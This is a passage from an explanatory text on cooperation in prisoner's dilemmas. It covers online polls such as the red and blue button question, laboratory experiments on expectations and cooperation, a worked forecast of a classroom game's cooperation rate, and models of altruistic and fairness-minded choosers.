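The choices of players who move first are harder to interpret, because a selfish player may cooperate to get the other player to cooperate in return. If 60% of partners cooperate after cooperation and none do after defection, cooperating first earns an average of 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.6 points, and defecting first earns 3.

When both players chose at the same time, 37% of Khadjavi and Lange's students cooperated, the same rate as among Shafir and Tversky's players who didn't know their partner's choice. Reciprocity alone could explain the students' rate, which lies between the two rates for players who moved second (almost zero and about 60%), if some conditional cooperators expected their partner to cooperate and others did not. But in Shafir and Tversky's experiment, reciprocity can account for less than half of the cooperation. *Interlude for Behavioral Economics*,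 a popular essay, treats Shafir and Tversky's result as overwhelming evidence for an instinctive version of superrationality over reciprocity. That is too strong, given how often people return cooperation when a partner openly moves first.

The replications help estimate how much cooperation needs another explanation. In the experiment where 37% cooperated without knowing the other player's choice and 16% cooperated with a known cooperator, at least 21 of the 37 percentage points, or 57%, came from people who would have defected on a known cooperator. The same calculation gives 53% for Busemeyer's experiment, 18% for Li and Taplin's and 16% for the 2026 experiment. These are minimum shares, because some people who would repay a known cooperator might defect when unsure. They also cover every explanation for the pattern, so quasi-magical thinking may account for a much smaller share.

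## Polls and surveys outside the laboratory

Online polls have asked tens of thousands of people at a time to choose between a safe option and a cooperative one, usually with nothing at stake. In most of these polls, a majority cooperated. But few of the games were prisoner's dilemmas, so their results can't be combined directly with the laboratory rates.

### A raffle that shrank with each defection

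In 2013 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, ended a survey of an online forum about rational thinking with a raffle for real money. People who chose to cooperate got one ticket, and people who chose to defect got four. The prize was $60 times the share of people who cooperated. Of the 1,389 people who took part, 995 (71.6%) cooperated, which made the prize about $43.

That left 995 + 4 × 394 = 2,571 tickets, each worth about 1.7 cents on average. A cooperator could therefore expect 1.7 cents and a defector 6.7 cents, whereas each player could have expected 4.3 cents if everyone had cooperated. One more defection lowered the prize by only about four cents, which hardly matters to someone with a one in 640 chance of winning it. The raffle was therefore a prisoner's dilemma with many players. (There is one odd exception. If everybody else defects, a lone cooperator has a tiny chance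 of winning four cents, while one more defector would reduce the prize to nothing.)

The cooperation rate was well above the roughly 50% found among American strangers in one-shot laboratory games. One likely reason is that defecting gained a player only five cents, which is barely different from playing for hypothetical money. Several members who explained their choices publicly said the sum was too small to deserve much thought. One cooperated for the pleasure of a small act of benevolence. Another, normally a firm supporter of cooperation, defected for fun because so little depended on it.

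Other members defected because any money Alexander didn't pay out stayed with him, and they saw no reason to prefer that a stranger have it. For someone who thinks this way, cooperating only moves money from one person to another, so the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The same argument applies to laboratory experiments, where unpaid money stays in the research budget, though students probably think about that less.

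The members were also unusual in their answers to the survey's question on Newcomb's problem. Of those who picked a side, 90% would take only the closed box, compared with 65% of Shafir and Tversky's players. People who favor that answer may be more willing to treat their own cooperation as a sign that like-minded people will cooperate.

Cooperating in the raffle had little relation to how generous people were. Cooperators were no more likely than defectors to give to charity. Members who called themselves effective altruists, meaning that they try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, gave an average of $2,503 a year to charity, compared with $523 for the others. But 73% of them cooperated, compared with 70% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among political views, support for feminism had the strongest link with cooperating, but the correlation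 was only 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation.

Alexander also asked for a 90% confidence interval for the share of people who would cooperate. He added this question about halfway through the survey, and 647 people gave usable answers. Only 53.5% of their intervals included the true rate, compared with about 90% if they had been well calibrated. The average interval ran from 28% to 72%, barely reaching the true rate. Most people whose intervals missed it had probably underestimated cooperation.

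### A game against a "clone"

Alexander later surveyed readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. In *Please Take The 2020 SSC Survey* (2019), he offered a large cash prize to up to two randomly selected respondents, depending on how they answered several games at the end. One was a two-player prisoner's dilemma against a "clone", another respondent with similar answers.

The survey drew 8,043 people. According to Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2020* (2020), Alexander picked this game at random from those in the survey, then picked a respondent and looked for someone similar. One of the two had cooperated and the other had defected, so the defector won the whole prize. The overall cooperation rate can't be estimated from a single pair, but this one shows that people with similar questionnaire answers don't always make the same choice.

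Some readers saw the clone as a reason to cooperate, but it can also be a reason to defect. One reader hesitated before cooperating because they thought a person like them would be more likely than average to defect. Another reader found 33 sets of identical answers in the published data. Some probably came from people who sent the form twice, which would make theirs the only entries in the survey with an actual clone. Most had cooperated.

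The complaint about the organiser's money came up again when a reader defected because they preferred that Alexander keep the prize. Alexander replied that the following year he would promise to burn whatever he didn't hand out, though he added that he probably wasn't serious. Burning the money would solve the problem, because defecting would then destroy money instead of leaving it with him.

### The extra-credit question

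The psychologist Dylan Selterman gives his students at the University of Maryland a choice between two and six extra points on their final paper. If more than 10% of the class choose six, nobody gets any. He wrote in *Life Itself is One Big Exercise of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) that about 80% of students choose two points each semester, short of the 90% needed. Every class but one had gone over the limit since he began using the question in 2008, and in that class exactly 10% chose six.

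Despite the title, this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Once more than 10% of the class have chosen six, everyone gets nothing, so a cooperator ends up no worse off than a defector. Choosing six even makes a student worse off when exactly 10% of the class have already chosen it.

Selterman calls six the "rational" choice, because one student's decision is very unlikely to affect the group. But it is also unlikely that choosing six will gain the student anything. Suppose that a class has 50 students and each of the other 49 has an independent 20% chance of choosing six. The result then depends on how many of the others do:

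- Fewer than five choose six, with a probability of 2.1%. Choosing six gains the student four points.
- Exactly five choose six, with a probability of 3.3%. Choosing six pushes the class over the limit, and the student loses two points.
- More than five choose six, with a probability of about 94.5%. The choice makes no difference.

The expected gain from choosing six is 4 × 0.021 − 2 × 0.033, or about 0.02 points. But the student's classmates lose a combined 118 points in the middle case, so choosing six reduces their expected total by about 3.9 points. A student who cares even 1% as much about a classmate's points as about their own should choose two. The selfish case for six is stronger if the student is less sure how many others will choose it, but Selterman's record gives little reason to expect a class to stay below the limit.

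When Selterman's question went viral in 2015, the polling firm YouGov asked the British public a version of it, with real reward points at stake. Respondents could choose 100 extra points or a smaller bonus of 20 or 25 (YouGov's article gives both figures), again with a limit of 10%. The larger bonus was chosen by 41%, about twice the share among Selterman's students.

People over 60 chose the smaller bonus more often than people aged 25 to 39 (64% against 51%), and people outside London chose it more often than Londoners. But in a national poll no single answer could plausibly decide the result, and anyone who expected at least a tenth of the country to ask for 100 points had nothing to gain or lose by either choice. Such a person's answer shows their attitude more than their willingness to give something up.

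### The red and blue button question

In the best-known poll of this kind, a Twitter user in 2023 asked people to choose a blue pill or a red pill. If more than half chose blue, everyone would live. Otherwise, only those who chose red would live. *Unrewarded Cooperation* (Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov, 2025) reports that more than 68,000 people answered and 65% chose blue, and that later polls on Reddit gave very similar results.

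In April 2026, the writer Tim Urban posted a version of the question online with buttons instead of pills. Reportedly, 58% of nearly 100,000 votes were for blue.

The following month, YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) put the question to a more representative sample, asking 562 American adults to imagine that everyone in the world had to press a red or a blue button in private. If more than 50% pressed blue, everyone would survive, and if less than 50% did, only those who pressed red would. Blue got 64%, red 19%, and 17% weren't sure. Another 550 people answered the same question with yellow in place of blue and purple in place of red. Yellow got 62%, purple 24%, and 14% weren't sure.

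A single voter faces these outcomes:

| | More than half press blue | Fewer than half press blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Press blue** | The voter lives, and so does everyone else | The voter dies with everyone else who pressed blue |
| **Press red** | The voter lives, and so does everyone else | The voter lives, and everyone who pressed blue dies |

A person who presses red survives whatever happens, so pressing blue never improves the voter's own chances. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because T, R and P are all equal and only S is lower. There is no temptation to defect, since pressing red while others press blue brings no extra reward. Mutual cooperation is also no better than mutual defection, because nobody dies if everyone presses red.

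Even so, universal blue is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. If all eight billion people press blue, a person who switches to red gains nothing, because they would have lived anyway. The same is true of any comfortable majority for blue. Universal red is also an equilibrium, because anyone who switched to blue would die. A minority for blue is not an equilibrium, because each person in it could have lived by pressing red.

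Universal red is more stable than universal blue, because a selfish player strictly prefers red if there is even a small chance that too few people will choose blue. Konovalov and colleagues therefore expected standard theory to favour universal red, and asked why so many people choose blue.

### The same game for money

Konovalov and colleagues turned the question into a game with small payments. In June and July 2024 they recruited 98 people through the crowd-work site Prolific and put them in groups of seven. Each person chose between a circle and a triangle. One shape always paid £1, while the other paid £1 if at least four of the seven chose it and nothing otherwise. The researchers varied which shape was safe from group to group, and this made no significant difference.

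Each group played ten rounds with the same members and saw the result after each round. Some groups played a version in which players who cooperated in vain got 50p instead of nothing, and others played one in which the full payment was £2.

| Version | Players | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1, or nothing if cooperation fails | 42 | 71% | 70% |
| £1, or 50p if cooperation fails | 42 | 64% | 59% |
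| £2, or nothing if cooperation fails | 14 | 71% | 44% |

The first round is the closest to a one-shot game, and 68% of all the players cooperated in it, close to the 65% in the original poll. Careless clicking can't explain this high rate. If 19% of these players tossed a coin, in line with Gupta and colleagues' estimate for Prolific, the rest must have cooperated about 72% of the time.

Excessive optimism can't explain it either. No belief about the others makes cooperating profitable, because even a player who is certain that the group will succeed gains nothing by joining in. Concern for the other players can explain it. If each of the other six cooperates with a probability of 70%, there is a 7% chance that two or fewer do, and a cooperator then loses £1. There is an 18.5% chance that exactly three do, and one more cooperator then saves each of those three £1. Cooperating therefore costs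 the player 7p on average and earns the others about 56p in total. Anyone who values £1 for another player at more than about 13p of their own money should cooperate. In the model that Konovalov and colleagues use, a player whose concern for others is limited to the worst-paid member of the group would need to give that concern a weight of about 28% to cooperate.

The size of the payments doesn't affect this calculation, because doubling the reward doubles both the cost and the benefit. Yet over ten rounds people cooperated much less when the reward was £2. Konovalov and colleagues revised their model to account for this, but the result is fragile because the £2 version had only two groups. Cooperation also started at 71% in both versions, and the gap opened during repeated play, when players were also reacting to each other. The experiment therefore offers no good evidence that stakes of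 this size matter for a single vote.

### What one blue vote can save

The same reasoning works when the whole world votes. Suppose a voter is unsure what share of people will press blue, and N other people are voting. Write f(0.5) for the probability density of that share at 50%, which measures how likely a nearly even result is. This treats the voter's choice as having no bearing on anyone else's.

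One vote changes the share by about 1/N, so it decides the result only if the others split almost exactly in half. The probability of that is about f(0.5)/N. If it does decide the result, it saves everyone else who pressed blue, which is about N/2 people. The expected number of lives saved is therefore

f(0.5)/N × N/2 = f(0.5)/2

The number of voters cancels out, because a single vote in a larger population is less likely to matter but saves more people when it does.

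If the forecast for blue is normally distributed with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, then 50% is one standard deviation below the mean, where the density is about 2.42. Among eight billion voters, a blue vote has about a one in 3.3 billion chance of saving four billion people, so it saves 1.2 other people on average. The voter's own risk is the probability that blue falls short, about 16%. Blue is therefore better for anyone who values a stranger's life at more than 13% of their own, which is close to the threshold in the seven-player game.

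The answer depends heavily on the forecast:

| Forecast for blue | Standard deviation | Other lives saved, on average | Risk of dying | Blue is better if a stranger's life counts for more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 points | 0.54 | 2% | 4% of one's own |
| 60% | 10 points | 1.21 | 16% | 13% |
| 60% | 20 points | 0.88 | 31% | 35% |
| 40% | 10 points | 1.21 | 84% | 70% |
| 30% | 10 points | 0.27 | 98% | 360% |

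If a forecast of the blue share has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, someone who values every life equally should press blue when the forecast is above about 37%. Below that, a blue vote mostly adds one more death. Caring about others therefore doesn't by itself determine which button to press, and a person who expects almost everyone to press red has a good reason to do the same.

Nobody would be at risk if everybody pressed red, so defenders of red can reply that blue voters create the danger themselves. But one voter can't make everybody press red, and the calculation takes other people's votes as they are. Saving everyone through red is also much harder, because it requires that practically nobody press blue, while a blue majority needs just over half the votes. A campaign for red that lowered the blue share from 64% to 45% would turn an outcome with no deaths into one in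 which 45% of the population died.

### How far the answers predict real choices

The polls differ in their rules, and in what people stood to lose:

| Question | Who answered | At stake | Cooperative answers | Prisoner's dilemma? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle, 2013 | 1,389 members of a forum | A prize of up to $60 | 71.6% | Yes, with many players |
| Extra credit, since 2008 | Selterman's students | Points on a paper | About 80% | No |
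| Bonus points, 2015 | YouGov's British respondents | Reward points | 59% | No |
| Pills, 2023 | Over 68,000 Twitter users | Nothing | 65% | No |
| Circle or triangle, 2024 | 98 people on Prolific | Up to £2 a round | 68% in round 1 | No |
| Buttons, April 2026 | Nearly 100,000 votes online | Nothing | 58% (reported) | No |
| Buttons, May 2026 | 562 American adults | Nothing | 64%, with 17% unsure | No |
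| Buttons in other colours, May 2026 | 550 American adults | Nothing | 62%, with 14% unsure | No |

Only the raffle comes close to measuring a cooperation rate in a prisoner's dilemma, and its players were an unusual group. The high figures for the button question are not evidence that people cooperate in two thirds of ordinary dilemmas, where each player does better by defecting.

Anyone who happened to see the Twitter poll could answer it, and tens of thousands of votes don't correct for that. With 68,000 answers, sampling error is about 0.4 points in either direction, but the pill poll and Urban's poll are seven points apart, so the difference must come from the audience, the wording or the date. YouGov's sample was much smaller, but it was weighted to match the adult population by age, sex, education, past vote and other characteristics. Its respondents were also self-selected, though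 to a lesser degree, because they had volunteered for a panel.

YouGov's 64% and Twitter's 65% aren't directly comparable, because YouGov allowed people to say they weren't sure, while the Twitter figure was a share of those who picked a pill. Among YouGov's respondents who picked a button, 77% chose blue and 72% chose yellow. If all the unsure respondents pressed red when they had to choose, blue would get 64%; if they split evenly, it would get about 72%. Twitter users were probably somewhat less inclined towards blue than Americans in general.

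Changing the colours made little difference overall, and the two-point gap between blue and yellow is well within the margin of error of about 5.5 points for each half of the sample. But 49% of Republicans pressed blue and 63% pressed yellow, while Democrats chose the two about equally often (75% and 73%). In American politics blue is the Democrats' colour and red the Republicans', so some Republicans may have been reluctant to press blue. Republicans chose red about as often as purple (32% and 29%), but 18% weren't sure when the choice was between blue and red, compared with 8% when it was between yellow and purple. Each of these groups had only about 160 people, so the shift could be partly chance.

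Respondents with a college degree pressed blue more often than those without (74% against 58%). The gap comes mostly from the 23% of people without a degree who weren't sure, compared with 7% of graduates, so it isn't good evidence that education makes people more cooperative. With yellow and purple buttons, the gap was three points.

YouGov kept the rest of the wording the same in both versions and named the safe button first each time. It didn't test other descriptions of the same rules. YouGov told people that "everyone survives" if blue wins, which makes blue sound like a rescue. People might answer differently if the question began by saying that anyone who presses red lives, and that blue voters die unless they are a majority. The paid game suggests that the rescue theme isn't essential, because people cooperated at a similar rate when the game used circles, triangles and pounds.

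It is harder to know what people would do if their lives depended on it. Someone answering a poll can enjoy choosing the generous option without taking any risk. Small payments don't remove this problem. In the Prolific game a cooperator gave up about 7p on average, and in the raffle about five cents. Romano's team found no significant difference between real and hypothetical money, but the amounts were also modest. Finalists in *Golden Balls* were 28 percentage points less likely to split large jackpots than small ones.

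If the prospect of death lowered the blue share by that much, YouGov's 77% would become 49%, and blue would narrowly lose. Nothing shows that the effect would be this large, and a television jackpot is a poor model of a vote in which strangers' lives are also at risk. But a careful voter should allow for the possibility, so a standard deviation of 20 points seems more realistic than 10. With a forecast of 60%, this raises a blue voter's risk of dying from 16% to 31%. Blue is then still the better choice for someone who values a stranger's life at half their own, but no longer for someone who values it at a quarter.

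## What people expect others to do, and how accurate they are

Voters facing the red and blue buttons and conditional cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma both need to predict what others will do. Players of the same game make very different predictions, and those who cooperate usually expect much more cooperation than those who defect.

### How experimenters ask

Some researchers ask people what they expect others to do. Heuer and Orland (2019), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked students how many of their ten partners would cooperate, and paid nothing for a correct answer. Without a reward for accuracy, some people will answer carelessly, and others may choose the answer that makes their own choice look reasonable.

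Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to think, but it can distort their answers. Charness and colleagues paid $3 for a guess within five percentage points of the true rate. Players understand this rule easily, and their attitude to risk doesn't affect their best answer. But it gives nobody a reason to guess below 5% or above 95%. It also rewards guessing the most likely rate instead of the average one. A student who thinks there is a 60% chance that about 20% of the room cooperated, and a 40% chance that about 80% did, should guess 20%, although the rate they expect on average is 44%.

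Dawes, Shaklee and Talarowski, in *On Getting People to Cooperate When Facing a Social Dilemma*, had each member of a group predict every other member's choice, and paid the most accurate predictors. This method makes people's predictions more extreme than their beliefs. Someone who thinks that each of the seven others has a 60% chance of defecting will get the most predictions right, on average, by predicting that all seven defect, while someone who puts the chance at 40% will do best by predicting that none do.

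Charness and colleagues asked players to guess how the whole room had chosen, and they asked only after everyone had made a choice, so players could hardly use their guesses to hedge their choices.

Asking beforehand carries a different risk, that the question may change what people choose. Heuer and Orland cite an experiment by Croson in which people who first had to guess their partner's choice cooperated about 30% less than people who didn't. But Charness and colleagues cite work by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker in which asking before or after made no difference to people's choices.

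### How strongly expecting and cooperating go together

The best-known early experiment is by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977). Eight strangers each chose between earning $2.50 and earning $12 while imposing a fine of $1.50 on all eight players, including themselves. If the other seven cooperated, a defector earned $8 more than by cooperating, but if all eight defected, nobody earned anything. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, reports that 31% cooperated in groups that couldn't discuss the game and 72% in groups that could. Some players asked to leave by the back door so that they wouldn't have to see the people who had betrayed them.

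Players who cooperated expected far more cooperation from others than defectors did. The correlation between players' choices and their predictions was 0.60 among 284 players, and 0.74 in a second study with 32. Since about half of all players cooperated, a correlation of 0.60 means the average cooperator's prediction was about 1.5 standard deviations above the average defector's. If the predictions followed bell curves, about 93% of cooperators expected more cooperation than the average defector did. The true difference in beliefs may have been smaller, because predicting people one by one exaggerates it. If the figure combines all the groups, discussion could also explain part of the correlation by raising both cooperation and expectations.

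Dawes points out that people who expect others to cooperate could have been less likely to cooperate themselves. A greedy player who expects the others to cooperate might defect to get a large payoff without hurting anyone much. A fearful player who expects them to defect would defect to avoid being exploited. A positive correlation between expecting cooperation and cooperating suggests that fear matters more than greed, or that something else links expectations and choices.

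*Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) pooled 212 results from studies conducted between 1960 and 2011. The average correlation between expecting one's partners to cooperate and cooperating oneself was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.62). If half the players cooperate and half expect cooperation, 79% of those who expect it cooperate, compared with 21% of those who don't. A general tendency to trust people, which questionnaires measure with statements such as "Most people are basically honest", predicted cooperation much less well. Its correlation was 0.26, which corresponds to 63% against 37% under the same assumption.

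The correlation between expecting others to cooperate and cooperating varies so much across studies that the 90% prediction interval for a new study runs from about zero to one. The average correlation was 0.65 in prisoner's dilemmas with a K-index of 0.33 and 0.45 in those with a K-index of 0.50, where the conflict of interest is smaller. Balliet and Van Lange suggest that people think harder about others' motives when the conflict is larger. The correlation was 0.48 in the United States and above 0.7 in Britain and Japan. It was the same in one-shot and repeated games.

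### Choosing how often to cooperate

In most experiments, a player who thinks 60% of the others will cooperate must still either cooperate or defect. Heuer and Orland let some players mix the two. They recruited 97 students at the University of Potsdam to play against ten others at once, with T = 85 cents, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 25. One group had to cooperate in all ten games or in none. The other group chose how many of the ten to cooperate in, and a computer picked which ones at random. This amounts to choosing a probability of cooperating, in steps of 10%.

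The flexible group cooperated 60% of the time and the all-or-nothing group 75%. Heuer and Orland had expected the flexible group to cooperate more, because people who wanted to match the others could cooperate part of the time instead of defecting out of fear. Both rates were high, probably because cooperating cost a player only 5 or 10 cents and gave the partner 50 or 55. The gap between the groups is less certain than the researchers' main test makes it look (p = 0.0003). That test ranks individual choices, and an all-or-nothing cooperator automatically ranks above everyone who chose 50% or 60%. Comparing the averages gives p = 0.04, and p = 0.10 after adjusting for what players expected.

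The correlation between expectations and choices was 0.40 in the flexible group and 0.14 in the other group. Most of the flexible players chose something between zero and ten, and the spread of their choices was almost the same as the spread of their expectations. It looks as if being able to choose intermediate amounts let people cooperate conditionally. But with fewer than 50 people in each group, chance would produce a difference this large between the correlations about one time in six. Balliet and Van Lange's results also suggest that expectations and choices would be only weakly linked in this game, because its K-index is 0.75.

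### Why they go together

Expecting others to cooperate might make people cooperate. People might instead decide first, or start to lean one way, and then assume others are like them or look for a belief that justifies their choice. Or some people's character might lead them both to cooperate and to think well of others.

*Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) gives the best evidence on how people's character relates to the cooperation they expect from others. Researchers often measure character by asking people to choose between ways of sharing points with a stranger, such as 500 each, 560 for oneself and 300 for the other, or 490 for oneself and 90 for the other. People who usually choose the equal split are classed as prosocial, and the rest as selfish or competitive. Across 33 studies with 4,793 people, prosocial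 people expected about 0.4 standard deviations more cooperation than selfish or competitive people did. Selfish and competitive people expected about the same amount.

Prosocial people expect more cooperation, but the difference is too small to explain the correlation between expecting cooperation and cooperating. In the pooled data, being prosocial correlates at 0.21 with expecting cooperation and at 0.32 with cooperating. If character were the only connection between expecting and cooperating, they would correlate at about 0.21 × 0.32 = 0.07. The actual correlation in these studies is 0.63. Even if the tests measure character so badly that both true correlations are twice as large, character would account for a correlation of only 0.27.

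There is weaker evidence against the idea that people adjust their stated expectations to justify a choice they have already made. If they did, the correlation between expectations and cooperation should be stronger when people are asked after choosing. Balliet and Van Lange found a correlation of 0.58 when people were asked before choosing and 0.55 when they were asked after, and Pletzer and colleagues take this as a sign that expectations come first. But someone who is already leaning towards cooperating can project that leaning onto others before choosing, so the timing of the question can't rule out projection.

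Pletzer and colleagues also found that expectations and cooperation correlated at 0.58 among people who were not prosocial, almost as strongly as among prosocial people (0.68). Expectations shouldn't affect what purely selfish players do in a one-shot game. The test may label some people not prosocial even though they would return cooperation, or people who cooperate for other reasons may expect others to do the same.

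Experiments that change beliefs directly provide the clearest test of whether beliefs influence choices. Charness and colleagues cite a study by Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker which found that they do. It used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that affects choices only by changing beliefs. The effect of the "Community" label also suggests that beliefs matter, since it disappeared when players didn't need to guess what the other would do.

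Telling players what their partner has done changes their beliefs as much as possible, because it moves their estimate of the chance that the partner cooperates to zero or 100%. In Khadjavi and Lange's sequential game, cooperation was almost zero when the partner had defected and about 60% when the partner had cooperated, a rise of six points for every ten points of belief. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, it rose from 3% to 16%, or just over one point for every ten. Among the players of Gächter and colleagues, who had to guess, a ten-point difference in expectations went with a difference of four to six points in cooperation. Beliefs could therefore account for all of this link or only about a quarter of it, depending on which experiment is the better guide. A sequential game probably overstates the effect of beliefs, because the second player is also repaying an act of trust.

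Expectations don't fully explain who cooperates. In the Charness experiment, students with higher cognitive skills cooperated more than the others, even though they expected less cooperation.

### How close the guesses come

On average, players who guess while taking part in a game come fairly close to the true rate:

| Who guessed | Average guess | Actual cooperation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and colleagues, non-players, R = $3 | 46% | 23% | +23 |
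| Same, R = $4 | 53% | 34% | +19 |
| Same, R = $5 | 56% | 51% | +5 |
| Same, R = $6 | 63% | 60% | +3 |
| Charness and colleagues, players, R = $5 | 48% | 51% | −3 |
| Croson, players | 45% | 55% | −10 |
| Heuer and Orland, flexible group | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| Heuer and Orland, all-or-nothing group | 66% | 75% | −9 |

People overestimate cooperation where it is rare and tend to underestimate it where it is common. The actual rates in the table span 52 percentage points, while the guesses span 21. Cooperation was also common in Scott Alexander's raffle, and most wrong guesses there were probably too low.

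Projection would produce this pattern among players. In the $5 version of the Charness game, cooperators guessed about 65% on average and defectors about 30%. Suppose they made the same guesses in every game, whatever the payoffs. If a share c of the players cooperated, the average guess would be

0.65c + 0.30(1 − c) = 0.30 + 0.35c

which is 38% when 23% cooperate and 56% when 75% do. The non-players had no choice of their own to project, but some may have asked themselves what they would have done, and others may have guessed near the middle because they had no idea.

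Individual guesses are much less accurate than the average guess. Gächter's players missed the true cooperation rate by 25 to 31 percentage points on average. Cooperators guess too high and defectors too low, so averaging their guesses cancels out part of the error. Someone forecasting the cooperation rate in a game would therefore do better to ask several people, including likely cooperators and likely defectors, than to rely on their own impression.

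Dawes reports that defectors predicted the overall cooperation rate more accurately than cooperators in two experiments, including the 1977 study. Defectors could have this advantage without knowing people better, since anyone who expects others to act as they do will be more accurate when most people do. In the $5 version of the Charness game, where players split almost evenly, cooperators overestimated the rate by 14 points and defectors underestimated it by 20. But about half the players in the 1977 study also cooperated, so expecting others to act like oneself may not fully explain the defectors' advantage.

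### Recognizing a cooperator

People can predict how many others will cooperate without knowing which ones. Dawes compares this to predicting coin tosses, where someone who guesses heads half the time is right about the overall rate but gets only half the tosses right. In the 1977 study, players were very poor at predicting who would cooperate, and defectors were no better at it than cooperators.

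Many of those players had spent about ten minutes talking to the people they were judging. In groups that talked about an unrelated subject, the incomes of people in their town, 32% of members cooperated, compared with 30% in groups that didn't talk. Getting to know someone a little apparently doesn't make people more cooperative. In the Amsterdam experiment by He and colleagues, silently looking at a partner for ten seconds hardly changed behavior either.

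Promises can help people predict whether others will cooperate, but only if people are free not to make them. In one version of the 1977 study, the experimenters required every member of the group to announce a choice after the discussion. Everyone promised to cooperate, so players couldn't use the promises to tell who would. In these groups 71% cooperated, compared with 72% in groups that had only discussed the game. In Amsterdam, where players could promise or stay silent, promises did help them judge their partners.

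On the game show *Golden Balls*, about 67% of finalists who voluntarily promised to split did so, compared with about 36% of those who didn't promise. A promise is therefore useful evidence that someone will cooperate, though about a third of these promises were false.

### Forecasting a particular game

A forecast should start from the studies most like the game in question. The forecaster can then adjust for differences in payoffs, players and setting, and move the estimate partway towards the overall average, because a few similar studies could all be unusual.

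Suppose 60 university students, half of them studying economics, are going to play once in a classroom without talking. The payoffs are T = $9, R = $6, P = $3 and S = $1, so the K-index is (6 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.375.

Four experiments had payoffs and players similar to those in the new game. The last column shows their cooperation rates adjusted to the new game's K-index. The adjustment for Charness is a linear interpolation between two versions of the game. The others are adjusted using the finding in *Institutions and Cooperation* that cooperation rises by about nine percentage points when K goes from 0.2 to 0.6.

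| Study | K-index | Cooperation | Adjusted to K = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and colleagues, R = $4 and R = $5 | 0.33 and 0.50 | 34% and 51% | 38% |
| Gächter and colleagues, students, game 4 | 0.38 | 38% | 38% |
| Khadjavi and Lange, students choosing simultaneously | 0.50 | 37% | 34% |
| He and colleagues, no talking | 0.33 | 21% | 22% |

The average across the four comparison groups is 33%. In the Frank experiment, economics majors cooperated 17 percentage points less than other students, which suggests subtracting 8.5 points for a class that is half economics majors. But this was a single experiment, and the comparison groups probably included some economics students too, so it is safer to subtract only about four points, which gives an estimate of 29%.

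The general average is about 50%, and online workers who played game 4 once cooperated 53% of the time. Both are reasons to raise the estimate. If the general average gets a quarter of the weight, the forecast is

0.75 × 29% + 0.25 × 50% ≈ 34%

The weight is a judgment, and a forecaster with only one or two similar studies should give the general average more.

The range should be wide because the true rates vary across American experiments, with a standard deviation of about 0.65 on the logit scale. The four similar studies vary less, so a standard deviation of 0.5 seems reasonable. The logit of 34% is −0.66, and adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.5 gives a 95% range of about 16% to 58% for the rate among students like these. With only 60 players, chance widens the range for the actual result to about 14% to 61%.

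Forecasters who feel that 34% is too low are probably too optimistic about games like this one, as the non-players were in the Charness experiment. Those who plan to cooperate should be especially suspicious of their own guess if it is high, and those who plan to defect should be suspicious if theirs is very low.

How much the width of the range matters depends on what the forecast is for. A student who will play against one random classmate can ignore the width and put the chance that this classmate cooperates at about one in three. The width would matter a great deal if the class won a prize only when most of its members cooperated, because the chance of that, only about 10% under this forecast, depends on the width.

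## The best choice when the two decisions are independent

If the other player's choice is unrelated to what the chooser does or how they decide, the probability p that the other player cooperates is the same for both options. In the standard example (T = $5, R = $3, P = $1, S = $0), cooperating earns 3p dollars on average, and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p dollars. Which option is better depends on what the chooser values.

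### Four choosers in the standard example

Someone who cares only about their own money gains, by defecting,

p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S) = 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

The gain from defecting is at least $1 and grows with p, so a selfish player who learns that people are more cooperative than expected has even more reason to defect.

Other choosers also count what the partner gets. Cooperating raises the partner's earnings by $3 if the partner cooperates and by $4 if the partner defects, or 4 − p on average. The chooser is in effect paying 1 + p dollars to give someone else 4 − p. If they value each of the partner's dollars at w of their own, they should cooperate when

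w(4 − p) > 1 + p

The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth called w the coefficient of effective sympathy. Someone who values both players' money equally (w = 1) always cooperates, since 4 − p is larger than 1 + p for every p. Someone who values the partner's money half as much as their own (w = 1/2) cooperates if 2 − p/2 > 1 + p, which is true when p is below 2/3. If the forecast is p = 45%, cooperating is better for anyone who values a dollar for the partner at more than about 41 cents of their own.

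A fourth chooser dislikes unequal outcomes. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that a player who earns x while the other earns y values the result at

x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures how much the player minds each dollar of being behind, and β how much they mind each dollar of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β is less than 1, because at β = 1 a player would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. With both weights at 0.6, the standard example becomes:

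| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 − 0.6 × 5 = −3 |
| **Defect** | 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better by 1 against a cooperator and worse by 4 against a defector. It is the better choice if p > 4(1 − p), which means p > 0.8.

For the standard example, the earlier forecasts were 40% to 50% cooperation among anonymous strangers and 70% to 80% after free conversation.

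| What the chooser values | Cooperate if | Best choice at 40–50% | Best choice at 70–80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own money | Never | Defect | Defect |
| Both players' money equally | Always | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| The partner's money at half weight | p is below 67% | Cooperate | Defect |
| Equality, with both weights at 0.6 | p is above 80% | Defect | Defect, but only just at the top of the range |

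The half-weight altruist cooperates with strangers who will probably defect and defects on those who will probably cooperate. This is because helping a defector costs the altruist $1 and gives the defector $4, while helping a cooperator costs $2 and gives the cooperator $3.

### The same choosers in other games

For an altruist with any weight w, the advantage of cooperating is larger against a cooperator than against a defector by

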